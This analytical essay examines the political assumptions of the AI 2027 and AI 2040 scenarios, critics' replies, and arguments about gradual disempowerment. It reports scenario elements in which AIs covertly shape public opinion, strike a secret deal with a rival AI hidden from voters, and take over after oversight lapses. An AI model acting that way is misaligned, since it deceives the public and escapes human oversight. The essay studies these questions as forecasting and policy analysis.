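AI 2027 acknowledges that the merger would be a political and legal nightmare if the other companies resisted, so in the scenario their chief executives cooperate in return for places in the merged project. Nobody seeks the voters' agreement. A month after a backlash against one powerful company, its share of the world's AI compute has more than doubled.

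### The 2028 election

The race ending never mentions the presidential election of 2028. The slowdown ending follows it from the primaries to the result.

In February 2028, job losses are accelerating, and populists on both left and right demand stricter controls. That month the president chooses to race China for military and economic dominance rather than make a deal. By Super Tuesday in March, AI is voters' top concern, and most of them want it to stop. OpenBrain's net approval is about −20%, better than the previous summer.

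In AI 2027, the vice president runs for president on having prevented OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence. All the candidates promise a safety net for people who lose their jobs, tough treatment of OpenBrain's leaders, and some way to beat China while staying safe.

This is the least convincing part of the scenario's politics. If most voters want AI to stop, a candidate who promises to stop it has an obvious opportunity, especially in a primary, where a committed minority can be enough to win. The populists who demanded controls in February should be looking for such a candidate or running themselves. The AI Futures Project itself advises testing scenarios by checking that every actor follows its incentives, and the candidates in this one do not seem to.

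The committee has to decide who may use Safer-3, which could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Its members support different candidates and can read the logs of each other's conversations with the AI, so none of them can get campaign advice in secret. Some argue that a sitting government should be able to ask the AI which policies people want, since this would help the public as well as the government. Others reply that the same reasoning applies to every candidate. The committee eventually gives both major parties equal access.

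Some members agree to this out of idealism, but the committee also fears whistleblowers and expects that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if it chose the next president. Public opinion affects the story here without protests or votes, because the members act to avoid a reaction they foresee. The effect is smaller than at the October vote, and it depends on a committee with divided loyalties and a rule that lets members see each other's logs, both of which the story could easily have left out.

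In May the president announces that superhuman AI exists, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. Both political parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses their job.

In July the United States and China agree on a treaty to end their arms race. They accept it partly because of public support for a deal, unease about the speed of progress, and the AIs' arguments that each side can check the other's compliance. The published treaty is a decoy for a private deal in which Safer-4 and its Chinese counterpart have divided up the resources of space. Safer-4 has told the White House about this deal, but voters don't know. Americans welcome the treaty, and the vice president's poll numbers rise sharply.

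In AI 2027, the vice president trails badly in March but leads by five points by September. At town halls, people ask who controls the AIs. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control them instead of an unelected committee. The vice president answers that Congress would be too slow. This satisfies most of the public, and the vice president wins easily in November.

AI 2027 attributes the swing to the treaty, a slower arms buildup and the government's decision to release more information. A superhuman AI had also been working to improve the public mood since May, so the technology voters were judging may have produced part of the lead. Giving the two campaigns equal access to the AI doesn't correct for this, because each party gets the same advice while the public version of the AI makes the whole country friendlier to the government's central policy.

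The election is another case of public opinion shifting a long way without effect, because the same committee controls the AIs before and after the vote. A different winner might have changed that. The committee's rules give seats to five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. An opposition president could have replaced the government's half of the committee in January 2029 and put Congress in charge, as the candidate had promised. AI 2027 does not explore this result, although it is voters' clearest chance in either ending to change who controls AI.

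In an appendix on who rules the future, AI 2027 says that this arrangement can't last and that the committee must eventually either give up its power or use AI to end democracy. The committee might give up power if its members split and some alert the press or Congress. Power could then spread to Congress and perhaps back to the public. But AI 2027 expects that the members would have settled the main struggle among themselves in 2028. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, describes the likely result as a form of "technofeudalism", in which a few dozen technology oligarchs and officials rule but are too divided to be crushingly dictatorial.

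### Speed, secrecy, China and persuasion

The scenario offers four explanations for why the public has so little influence: events move too fast, the public does not know about them, officials are afraid of losing to China, and later the AIs themselves influence politics. Readers can use the dates in the story to check how much each one explains.

Speed is a good explanation for the lack of a licensing system in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain announces AGI in July, and the committee votes in October, the same month as the leak. Congress could hardly design and pass a licensing system in that time, let alone enforce one. But the Washington protest takes place about a year before the vote, which leaves enough time for hearings, state laws and an election. Congress also seems to pass its payments for displaced workers within weeks of the vote, so it can act quickly when it wants to. AI 2027 needed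 another explanation for why a year of public hostility produced so little before the leak.

Secrecy is a strong explanation for the public's lack of influence in the first half of 2027. In January, only about 200 people at OpenBrain, some 50 government officials and a number of Chinese spies know the full abilities of Agent-2. The AI Futures Project argues that the public is already months behind laboratories' internal capabilities, and that a delay of a few months will hide far more once AI speeds up research. The explanation weakens in July, when anyone can try an AI that outperforms OpenBrain's typical employee, and it fails after the October leak. In the race ending, the public knows about Agent-4, the evidence against it and China's offer of a pause, but still has no effect on events.

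Fear of China explains the officials' goals better than their power to carry them out. DeepCent is two months behind when the committee votes, and members worry that a pause would hand China the lead. The columnist Ross Douthat asked JD Vance, the real vice president, who had read the scenario, whether the US government could pause if AI were getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause even if the United States did.

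In the story, though, China wants a pause. Its diplomats raise the idea of an arms control treaty in August and get nowhere, it joins the international calls for a pause in October, and in November of the race ending it makes its offer. The president refuses because the United States is ahead. The slowdown ending also shows that America could have stopped without permanently losing its lead. OpenBrain loses its lead by December, but the merger leaves it with five times as much compute as DeepCent, and it gradually pulls ahead again. Negotiations would probably be hard, since neither government trusts the technical means of verifying what the other is doing, but the president in the race ending never starts them.

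In AI 2027, AI influence over politics comes too late to be the main reason protests and polls have no effect. Agent-5 does not exist until November 2027, and senior members of Congress start talking to it in December.

After that date, the scenario depends more on AI's political skill than AI 2027 acknowledges. AI 2027 states in an appendix that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. After the political forecaster Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova questioned on their podcast whether AI could manipulate people so well, the AI Futures Project said it suspected that AI would be good at manipulation, but that its overall forecast did not depend on this.

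A typical lobbyist might keep a president on side, but it is harder to see how one could turn the massive backlash of October into the "incredible optimism" of the Christmas holidays. A booming economy and the absence of any disaster would help, but two months is very little time for a country to forget a leak of that kind. Both endings of AI 2027 then describe, in almost the same words, AIs in government managing the transition so skilfully that people are happy to lose their jobs. Without that assumption, the layoffs of 2028 would probably produce a second and larger backlash before an election.

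### Critics and the authors' replies

Several early critics thought that *AI 2027* had misjudged the public, though they disagreed about the direction. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained argued that it underestimated how unhappy people would be about AIs that can hack on their own. The AI Futures Project replied by forecasting that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the most important problem in Gallup's poll in 2027. The group said that the most alarming abilities would stay secret and that even issues that worry many people tend to score low in the poll. Climate change had scored only 1% the month before the group's reply.

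That reply is hard to reconcile with the scenario, where the figure reaches 20% by October 2027. They can both be right if the 4% describes the months before the leak, but then the leak would have to raise the figure fivefold within weeks. The group later graded its own predictions and found no rise in the survey it was tracking, which supports its cautious reply more than the scenario's sudden increase.

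Max Harms made nearly the opposite criticism. He expected AI companies to be more popular than OpenBrain is in the story, and expected the public not to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models. The AI Futures Project replied that OpenAI's net approval was already −24% and would fall further as people lost their jobs. This is a reasonable defence of OpenBrain's −35%, but it does not address whether the public would take AI seriously. If people care little about AI, their disapproval of OpenBrain would have few consequences.

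Anton Leicht raised the most fundamental objection, that AI progress tends to slow itself down as AI becomes more important. Start-ups turn into cautious corporate suppliers, serving customers uses up compute that could have gone to research, and society pushes back. The AI Futures Project agreed that these effects were real, but said that most of the development in its scenario happens behind closed doors, before AI has spread much further through society. Leicht had expected this answer, and wrote that investors and governments are gambling on AI and will need to see successful products before they commit more.

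The group replied that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations could keep investors interested for that long. It pointed out that Safe Superintelligence had reached a valuation of $30 billion without making a product. This answers the concern about investors fairly well, but Leicht had also mentioned the support that governments give through regulation. A private demonstration does not settle a planning dispute over a data centre, and a president who has to defend AI to hostile voters needs something to show them. In the scenario, OpenBrain itself releases a product in July 2027, which puts millions of people in contact with AI three months before the vote.

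*An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, a rival scenario, describes a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests that slow the growth of compute and delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project accepted that this could happen and explained why its own story contains no such shocks. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, an author who always picks the most likely next step will leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

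*AI 2027* therefore gives the public a weak role partly because it was written as a series of likely steps. Such a story can be unlikely as a whole, and it tends to miss disruptions of every kind, including political ones. The shocks are also unlikely to be independent, since a crash that destroyed jobs would make unrest more likely. This dependence lowers the chance of seeing at least one shock but raises the chance of seeing several together, so a timeline with all three is more likely than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests.

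Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, has also said that the scenario depicts an incompetent government captured by corporate lobbyists, not what a competent government would do. This helps explain the president's indifference to voters. The story is therefore a forecast about a particular kind of government, and a more responsive one would probably lead to a different ending.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have also moved. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion shifted from 2027 to 2028 while he and his co-authors were writing the scenario. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. His co-authors had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. *AI 2027* puts the full automation of coding in March 2027, whereas Kokotajlo's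 later median was mid-2028.

A delay of about fifteen months would matter a great deal to the politics, because the committee's vote would fall around January 2029, when a newly elected president takes office. AI 2027 places the vote seven months after coding is automated, so this date assumes that automation comes in mid-2028 and everything else keeps the same pace. Voters would choose a president shortly before the decision about Agent-4, with AI systems already doing the work of programmers, and the government's members of the committee might be in their first or last days in the job.

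## AI 2040: an election that leads to a treaty

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, American voters choose a president before the decisive moment. AI dominates the 2028 campaign, and the winner makes a deal with China to slow the technology down. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this course and thinks it is plausible enough to aim for.

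The authors think such a deal is unlikely. They put the odds of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a late July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports a slightly lower range of 3–15%. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right course even if the audience would probably not listen.

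### From the campaign to the handover

An AI Transparency Act of 2027 changes little, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. Through 2028 the AI companies grow richer but still haven't fully automated coding. Software engineers spend much of their time managing AI agents, and there are still plenty of well-paid jobs for them. Other workers are starting to feel the effects too, and this is enough to make AI the main topic of the election. Both candidates face constant questions about it and try out increasingly dramatic ideas. (One reader of the launch post thought the winning idea would be a government takeover of the companies.)

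Other writers also expect an election about AI. The Council on Foreign Relations predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of 2028, even though it was a "total nonfactor" in 2024. Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, expects the race to depend on how candidates would cope with the upheaval AI causes. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI* argues that AI probably won't be one of voters' top two concerns by the primaries, but that their concerns are so fragmented that a small rise could bring AI level with immigration. That would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire.

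In 2029 the president proposes that the United States and China regulate AI together. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why China agrees. Its leaders share American worries about speed and social disruption, and because they are losing the race, an enforced tie would help them. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat:

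1. The two countries pause AI development for about six months while they set up inspections.
2. They take control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies have to publish how they train their models, but customers' use of AI stays private.
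4. Each country gains the power to disable or seize the other's new data centres, either through remote kill switches or because the rival has built them in a third country, such as Mongolia or Canada.

Other countries join the treaty over the next year or two, and each regulates its own companies. In the early 2030s development speeds up again, under a ceiling on AI capability that the United States and China raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts, and billions of copies of it work on making more advanced AI safe.

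This slowdown would still feel faster than any period in history. By 2032–33 the economy grows about 85% a year, and governments cap growth at one doubling a year. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario's figure of 60 million AI agents in 2033, running nonstop at 20 times human speed. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone receives a citizen's dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

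In 2040, once researchers are sure that the AIs share human goals, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make day-to-day policy, but if one of them attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. Superintelligence follows soon after.

### The plans the president turns down

A flowchart in the scenario shows the president's main options after the election. Besides Plan A, there are four:

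- Plan D (default, or do nothing): the companies race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they can, and the government helps them in order to beat China.
- Plan C (burn the lead): the government adds safety rules, but only as many as the American lead allows, which means a delay of a few months at most.
- Plan B: the government adds the same kind of rules and also tries to hold China back, for example by sabotaging its AI projects.
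- Plan S (shut it all down): the major powers agree to halt AI development for an unspecified period.

The AI Futures Project wrote a short scenario for each alternative. In those for Plans B, C and D, the United States and China negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance, and that refusal is part of the reason they race.

Plan S has the clearest popular support. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that large parts of the public would probably demand it, and that many people are already very anti-AI. The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A because it expects any deal to break down eventually and wants to use the time to make progress on safety research with the help of advanced AI. In the launch discussion, though, it conceded that Plan S might be better. The election explains why the president has to do something about AI, but not why the president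 picks Plan A over the plan that many voters want.

### Where the political will comes from

The story depends on four sources of political will:

| Source | What produces it | What it changes | Type of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public alarm (2027–28) | Disruption at work and frightening AI incidents | AI dominates the election | Endogenous |
| A wise president (2029) | The authors' assumption | The United States offers a deal that China can accept | Exogenous |
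| Trusted AI forecasters (2030s) | Better AI, and an assumption that people believe it | Voters and politicians accept large reforms | Mostly exogenous |
| Citizen's dividend (from 2033) | Mass unemployment | People without jobs keep an income and a stake in the deal | Endogenous |

The public alarm is the best-developed of these. *Total research transparency would be nice* praises the scenario for showing how demand for a deal could grow out of anxiety about jobs and more "Mythos moments", a reference to an Anthropic model whose abilities alarmed officials. If there had been half as many incidents and lost jobs, the campaign might have focused on another issue.

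Kokotajlo decides what the public in the story worries about by working out what would be in people's interest, though he accepts that real people may be confused about their interests. He doesn't trust anyone's predictions of public concerns, because almost everyone expected jobs to be the main one, and then many Americans turned out to worry about AI takeover and the water that data centres use. His method makes the public in the story more likely than the real public to support the authors' plan.

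"AI 2040" openly assumes a wise president. Alexander writes that America is foresighted "by narrative fiat", while other countries follow their incentives. The scenario also gives the president an ordinary motive, which is fear of what will happen to him after he leaves office in a transformed world. Kokotajlo argues that real governments can change course quickly. His example is the Trump administration, which went from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models, over fears that users could bypass its safeguards. That order shows that an alarmed White House can act fast, but it is little evidence that voters can make it act.

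Even a wise president would need other people's cooperation. Friedman writes that "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus" and points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts decide property claims, states influence energy and construction, and the Senate has to consent to treaties.

*AI 2040* uses AI advisers to answer readers who doubt that American politics could manage so many reforms. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes a world in which voters, politicians and journalists rely on these advisers to predict what policies will do. The advisers can argue convincingly that the recommended policies will work and that the alternatives lead to mass poverty or worse. Better AI would make the forecasts more accurate, but people would still have to believe them. Kokotajlo himself warns that a company could secretly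 train its chatbot to favour a political candidate. Publishing how companies train their models would make this harder to hide, but most voters would never read the records and would have to trust the experts who did.

The dividend is a response to events in the story, but in real politics, according to Gardels, Democrats, Republicans and the big technology companies are already converging on the idea of a public stake in AI wealth. The amounts in the scenario are hard to picture, because the dividend grows 64-fold in two years while the cap on growth would let the economy grow only fourfold. The dividend can rise this fast because the government ties it to compute production, which grows much faster than the rest of the economy.

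The dividend makes the slowdown easier for people to live with, but because it is tied to compute, voters gain whenever the country produces more compute. A candidate could promise to raise the dividend by loosening the limits.

### The elections of the 2030s

The deal starts in 2029 and has to last until 2040, so it must survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and also the 2040 election if the handover comes late in the year. Friedman reports that AI 2040 puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If this risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, or 23% per presidential term, and the deal would have slightly less than an even chance of reaching 2040 intact. An 80% chance of surviving three elections would require about a 93% chance at each one.

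The deal may be hardest to defend in its first few years. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion expects share prices to crash when the governments announce it, because investors have already priced in rapid AI growth. The next congressional elections would follow in November 2030. In Alexander's timeline, the dividend doesn't start until 2033, so the president would have to defend the deal in the 2032 election before anyone had received a payment.

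The deal also has to produce results. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most of them resemble *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in these games the public is very angry "but usually doesn't accomplish much". In about ten games, the United States and China wanted a deal like Plan A from the start, and these games went much better on average. But in one of them, the two countries limited compute without making research transparent, and made little progress on safety over several years. A new administration then "let off the brakes", and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened roughly twice.

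Quitting the deal would do more economic harm over time, which might protect it from a hostile president. If it broke down, each country could destroy the other's new data centres. By the mid-2030s those data centres would support much of the economy, so a candidate who promised to leave the deal would be putting voters' incomes at risk. This is the scenario's best mechanism for getting the deal through elections, because it works even if voters no longer fear AI. But voters would have to believe that China would actually destroy the data centres. Friedman also worries that a country might be tempted to strike such vulnerable data centres first, or might destroy them in a false alarm.

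Keeping voters' attention is another problem. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that in *AI 2027* everything else gets "steamrolled" by AI. A decade-long slowdown leaves far more time for wars, recessions and scandals to compete with AI for attention. He also expects AI to destroy and rebuild political factions by 2037, so the coalition that supported the deal in 2029 might no longer exist when the winner of the 2036 election takes office.

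Enforcement could also weaken without anyone deciding to end the deal. A commenter in the launch discussion imagines an American AI agency with 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they worried that an ocean data centre would harm fish. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes too little about a new training method. By the time the agency has raised this with India's regulators, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. When a test later suggests that the method makes AIs more likely to scheme against their users, the president is busy with a war in the Middle East. The commenter concludes that regulating algorithms this way couldn't slow progress by more than a factor of two.

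The same commenter would rather destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips. The commenter estimates that rebuilding them and training leading AIs again would take 10 to 20 years, so a new president couldn't quickly undo the decision. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret AI project would then be a bigger threat because other countries would have no advanced AI.

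Past agreements suggest that a deal's legal form also matters. Alexander uses arms control to argue that Plan A should finish within a decade or two, noting that the Iran nuclear agreement "barely made it two years". President Obama never submitted that agreement to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia that the Senate approved, lasted from 2011 until 2026, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A president can still withdraw from a treaty the Senate approved, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but Senate approval gives a deal supporters outside the White House.

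### Richard Ngo's critique

The most detailed criticism of the scenario's politics came from Richard Ngo, a part-time consultant to the AI Futures Project. The group paid for the critique and asked Ngo to publish it alongside the launch, but didn't review the text. Ngo warns readers not to treat it as fully unbiased.

Ngo mainly objects that the scenario is built around a race with China. He expects AI to seriously disrupt politics in both countries well before superintelligence, and this to make both governments cautious. In the United States, each party would fear that the other could use AI against it. Republicans remember a decade of social media censorship, and Democrats worry about the power of technology entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. In China, the main conflict is between the Communist Party and the population it controls. AI could help the Party with surveillance and censorship,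 but it could also give citizens new ways to express discontent.

Ngo doubts that fear of a foreign rival would outweigh these domestic fears. The United States could have competed much harder with the Soviet Union during the Cold War if conflicts over civil rights and the Vietnam War had not divided it. Vietnam is an awkward example, since America fought there in large part to oppose communism. It still supports the narrower point that the public can turn against a policy even when the government justifies it with a foreign threat.

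He also thinks talk of a race is partly self-fulfilling. When people who worry about AI safety treat racing as the default, cooperation looks naive, and each government has more reason to expect the worst from the other. He draws a comparison with the mathematician John von Neumann, whose abstract reasoning led him to favour a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Many frictions kept the United States and the Soviet Union from the war von Neumann expected.

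Ngo concludes that even if the world eventually needs a treaty with strict verification, the treaty would be more durable if it built on laws that each country had already passed. A deal that leaders imposed from above could also help them gather power at home. Domestic laws would be harder to undo after an election, because a new president can withdraw from an international agreement without Congress but would need Congress to repeal a law. By then, companies, agencies and courts would have adapted to it.

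Ngo also criticizes how the scenario handles consent. AI safety becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and governments hand over power in 2040. Ngo argues that even if experts were confident by then, most people could not understand and agree to the change so quickly. A coordinated handover also seems to leave the decision to international regulators, when each country's citizens should be able to decide how much influence AI has there. Ngo advised the group to remove every date after the deal, because the pace should depend on things nobody can predict, including what citizens vote for.

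The scenario makes this problem worse by mixing predictions with recommendations. Readers can't easily tell whether the authors want a handover in 2040 or think that nothing slower is politically possible. Ngo worries that a group known for its concern about safety makes slower options look unrealistic by recommending such rapid change. He also doubts that capabilities will take off as sharply as the scenario assumes, since AI's effects on the world have so far lagged well behind its test scores.

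### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo accepts much of the argument about domestic politics. He told 80,000 Hours that the scenario was too "DC-brained" because it assumed that America couldn't regulate AI until other countries did the same, when large parts of the American public already want heavy regulation whatever other countries do. He now wishes the scenario had the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. He thinks this would be more plausible and a better strategy, since China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already restricted its own companies.

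One domestic rule he suggests resembles the group's pacing proposal, but with 80% of compute for customers and 20% for research and training. He estimates that this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. He thinks China might catch up, but only a little, because much of its progress depends on copying American work.

Timing is another reason to start with domestic law. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, but the deal in the scenario starts in 2029. His forecast implies about an even chance that the winner of the 2028 election would take office after the takeoff had begun. A domestic law could pass before the election and without China's agreement.

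The scenario's defenders have a weaker answer on consent. Alexander says that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should give them until 2100. But that wait would come after the handover, and Ngo objects to the handover itself. The plan allows the pause before the handover to continue until safety is solved, so governments could also use that time to hold a referendum or an election on whether to hand over.

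Kokotajlo rejects the criticism about takeoff speed. He points out that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an important effect on the world. The two disagreements are connected because domestic disruption can make governments cautious only if it arrives before the takeoff ends.

### Would domestic politics restrain China?

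Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, so public discontent would affect them mainly through their fear of unrest. Ngo argues that they care more about stability than American leaders do and plan for it better, so they will probably prefer to proceed cautiously.

China's own rules support part of this. Its 2023 regulations on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment. The regulations exempt research and development that companies don't offer to the public, so they limit what ordinary people can do with AI without restricting work inside laboratories.

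The government has also promoted rapid adoption of AI, and its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan set a target of more than 70% use of new AI devices and agents by 2027. Friedman argues that the Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, and AI as a tool for managing society and strengthening the state. On this view, concern for stability could lead the Party to invest more in AI as easily as less.

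Kokotajlo explains any restraint differently. He suspects Chinese leaders don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe time is on their side. A government that expects to win in the long run may look cautious for now, but it could start racing if it thought America was about to build superintelligence first.

Friedman also suggests that Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI they control to stronger AI under international rules. That would support Ngo's doubts about an all-out race. It would also make Plan A harder to negotiate, because the deal requires China to open its research to foreign governments and the public.

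## Scenarios in which citizens lose their power to object

In *AI 2040*, most Americans live on a government dividend instead of wages by the late 2030s. The scenario assumes that voters can still choose that government and hold it to its promises. Other writers doubt that a state would keep listening to people whose work, taxes and military service it no longer needed. In their scenarios, AI weakens the public's political power, so people may be unable to stop something they could have stopped a decade earlier.

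### Why states need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without a coup or a rebellion by AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought, so whoever is in charge has a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second reason may matter even more than elections, and that people overlook it because no society has ever lacked it.

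For states, the argument has five steps:

1. A state needs people to work in its economy and its offices, to pay taxes, and to serve in its army and police.
2. This need gives rulers a reason to treat people well. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that it pushed states to develop more responsive institutions. For example, states that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers invested in schools and extended political rights.
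3. AI takes over the work. Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, and automated surveillance and weapons replace police officers and soldiers.
4. Rulers then lose little by ignoring people's wishes or taking away their rights.
5. Elections may continue, but less and less depends on them.

Citizens can lose their power to object without anyone intending it. A ministry replaces staff with AI because it is cheaper and works through the night. A government that keeps human analysts and officers worries that rival countries will overtake it. Leaders also like staff who won't take bribes, build their own following or object on principle.

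In the milder version of the scenario, crime falls and public services improve. Politicians still make decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. (Officials in *AI 2027* similarly accept almost all of Agent-5's recommendations.) Citizens can vote and protest, but they no longer understand their government well enough to criticise it. In the harsher version, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance to manage.

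### Whether people would notice in time

Kulveit and colleagues raise the objection that people might see what was happening and organise to stop it, but they give several reasons to doubt this.

Citizens' loss of influence may come with prosperity. In one simplified model, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before AI can do every task. People would have the least to complain about while employers still needed them. By the time wages collapsed, a strike would do little harm to employers.

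Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. AI may also give governments enough influence over what people read and believe to make it harder for citizens to organise. Limits on AI cost money, so companies have a reason to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't. The authors therefore expect such limits to work mostly as stopgaps.

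If AI puts most people out of work, they will probably demand that the state share out the profits. This could weaken them politically, because people who used to fund the government would then depend on it for their income, and the state would gain economic leverage over them. The dividend in *AI 2040* creates this kind of dependence, and people without jobs would have little except their votes to protect their payments.

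Different kinds of resistance would stop working at different times. Strikes would lose their force once employers can replace the strikers. Street protest may work for longer, until the state can predict unrest and break it up without human police. Voting could survive to the end as a formality. Kulveit and colleagues give no dates for these changes, and they list finding such tipping points as an open research question.

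Delay gives the public more time to act in a fast takeoff, but it is dangerous in this scenario because a long delay may leave the public angrier and less powerful. The political brake described earlier multiplies the strength of opposition, *A*, by the share of research compute that opposition would remove at full strength, *β*. Suppose that *A* grows from 0.2 to 0.8 over ten years, while *β* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because the state needs its citizens less. Opposition would remove 10% of research compute at the start but only 8% at the end, despite being four times as strong.

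*Gradual Disempowerment* describes very little organised opposition, so it contains almost no explicit politics. Its reasoning implies that politics at first both shapes events and responds to them, but later only responds. Public objections can therefore change what happens only if they come early.

### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), but focus more on money. They compare a country that relies on AI for its income to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a natural resource such as oil. These states often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine blame much of this on incentives. A ruler whose money comes from oil earns nothing extra by building better schools, and needs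 only enough roads and ports to ship the oil.

They expect AI to create the same incentives in a stronger form, because it could replace the people an oil state still needs to run its wells, offices and army. Unlike AI, oil can also run out, which gives countries such as Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to rely on AI companies to that extent, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold. But Norway is a poor example of the curse, because it is one of the best-governed countries in the world and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

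*The Intelligence Curse* explains Norway's case by saying that the country was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. It cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Autocracies also vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine use, explain the difference by arguing that rulers who feared a revolt, as Oman's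 did, built welfare states to prevent one.

Drago and Laine also point to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the world's poorest countries despite its vast mineral wealth. But it differs from Norway in too many ways for that contrast to prove much about incentives. Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison because their resource incomes were so similar. Their governments nevertheless treated their people very differently, which is hard to explain with a theory based mainly on where governments get their money.

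Drago and Laine reply that the threat of revolt won't protect people from an AI-powered autocracy. The ruler would still have no economic reason to care about the population, and could return to repression once the danger had passed. AI surveillance would also reveal most plots early, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, but they don't think it is sufficient, because the same incentives would keep working against democratic institutions. They therefore also want developers to build technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful.

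The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho treats this outcome as less likely. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he describes a similar breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. He also accepts that AI might create a world of great abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Does economic usefulness secure rights?

Some historical evidence supports the theory that citizens' power rests on their economic usefulness. South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies that invested heavily in education, and Kulveit and colleagues credit this with helping both become democracies about two generations later.

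In another example, *The Intelligence Curse* describes how bronze weapons, which were effective but scarce, let a small elite in chariots dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary people. Power then spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. Still, an army of ordinary people did not guarantee them a say in government, since iron-armed infantry served the kings of Assyria as well as the citizens of Athens.

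Useful people have also lacked rights. Enslaved people in the American South grew the country's most valuable export, and slaveholders denied them rights largely because their labour was worth so much. The Soviet Union educated its workers and drafted millions of soldiers, yet held no competitive elections for most of its history.

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites the political scientist Agustina Paglayan on the origins of public education, but her research emphasises rulers who built schools to teach obedience after violent unrest. This fits a theory based on fear of revolt better than one based on demand for skilled workers.

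Other people have gained or kept rights without much economic leverage. India gave every adult the vote after independence, when most Indians were poor and few paid income tax. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers, so governments are very reluctant to cut their pensions.

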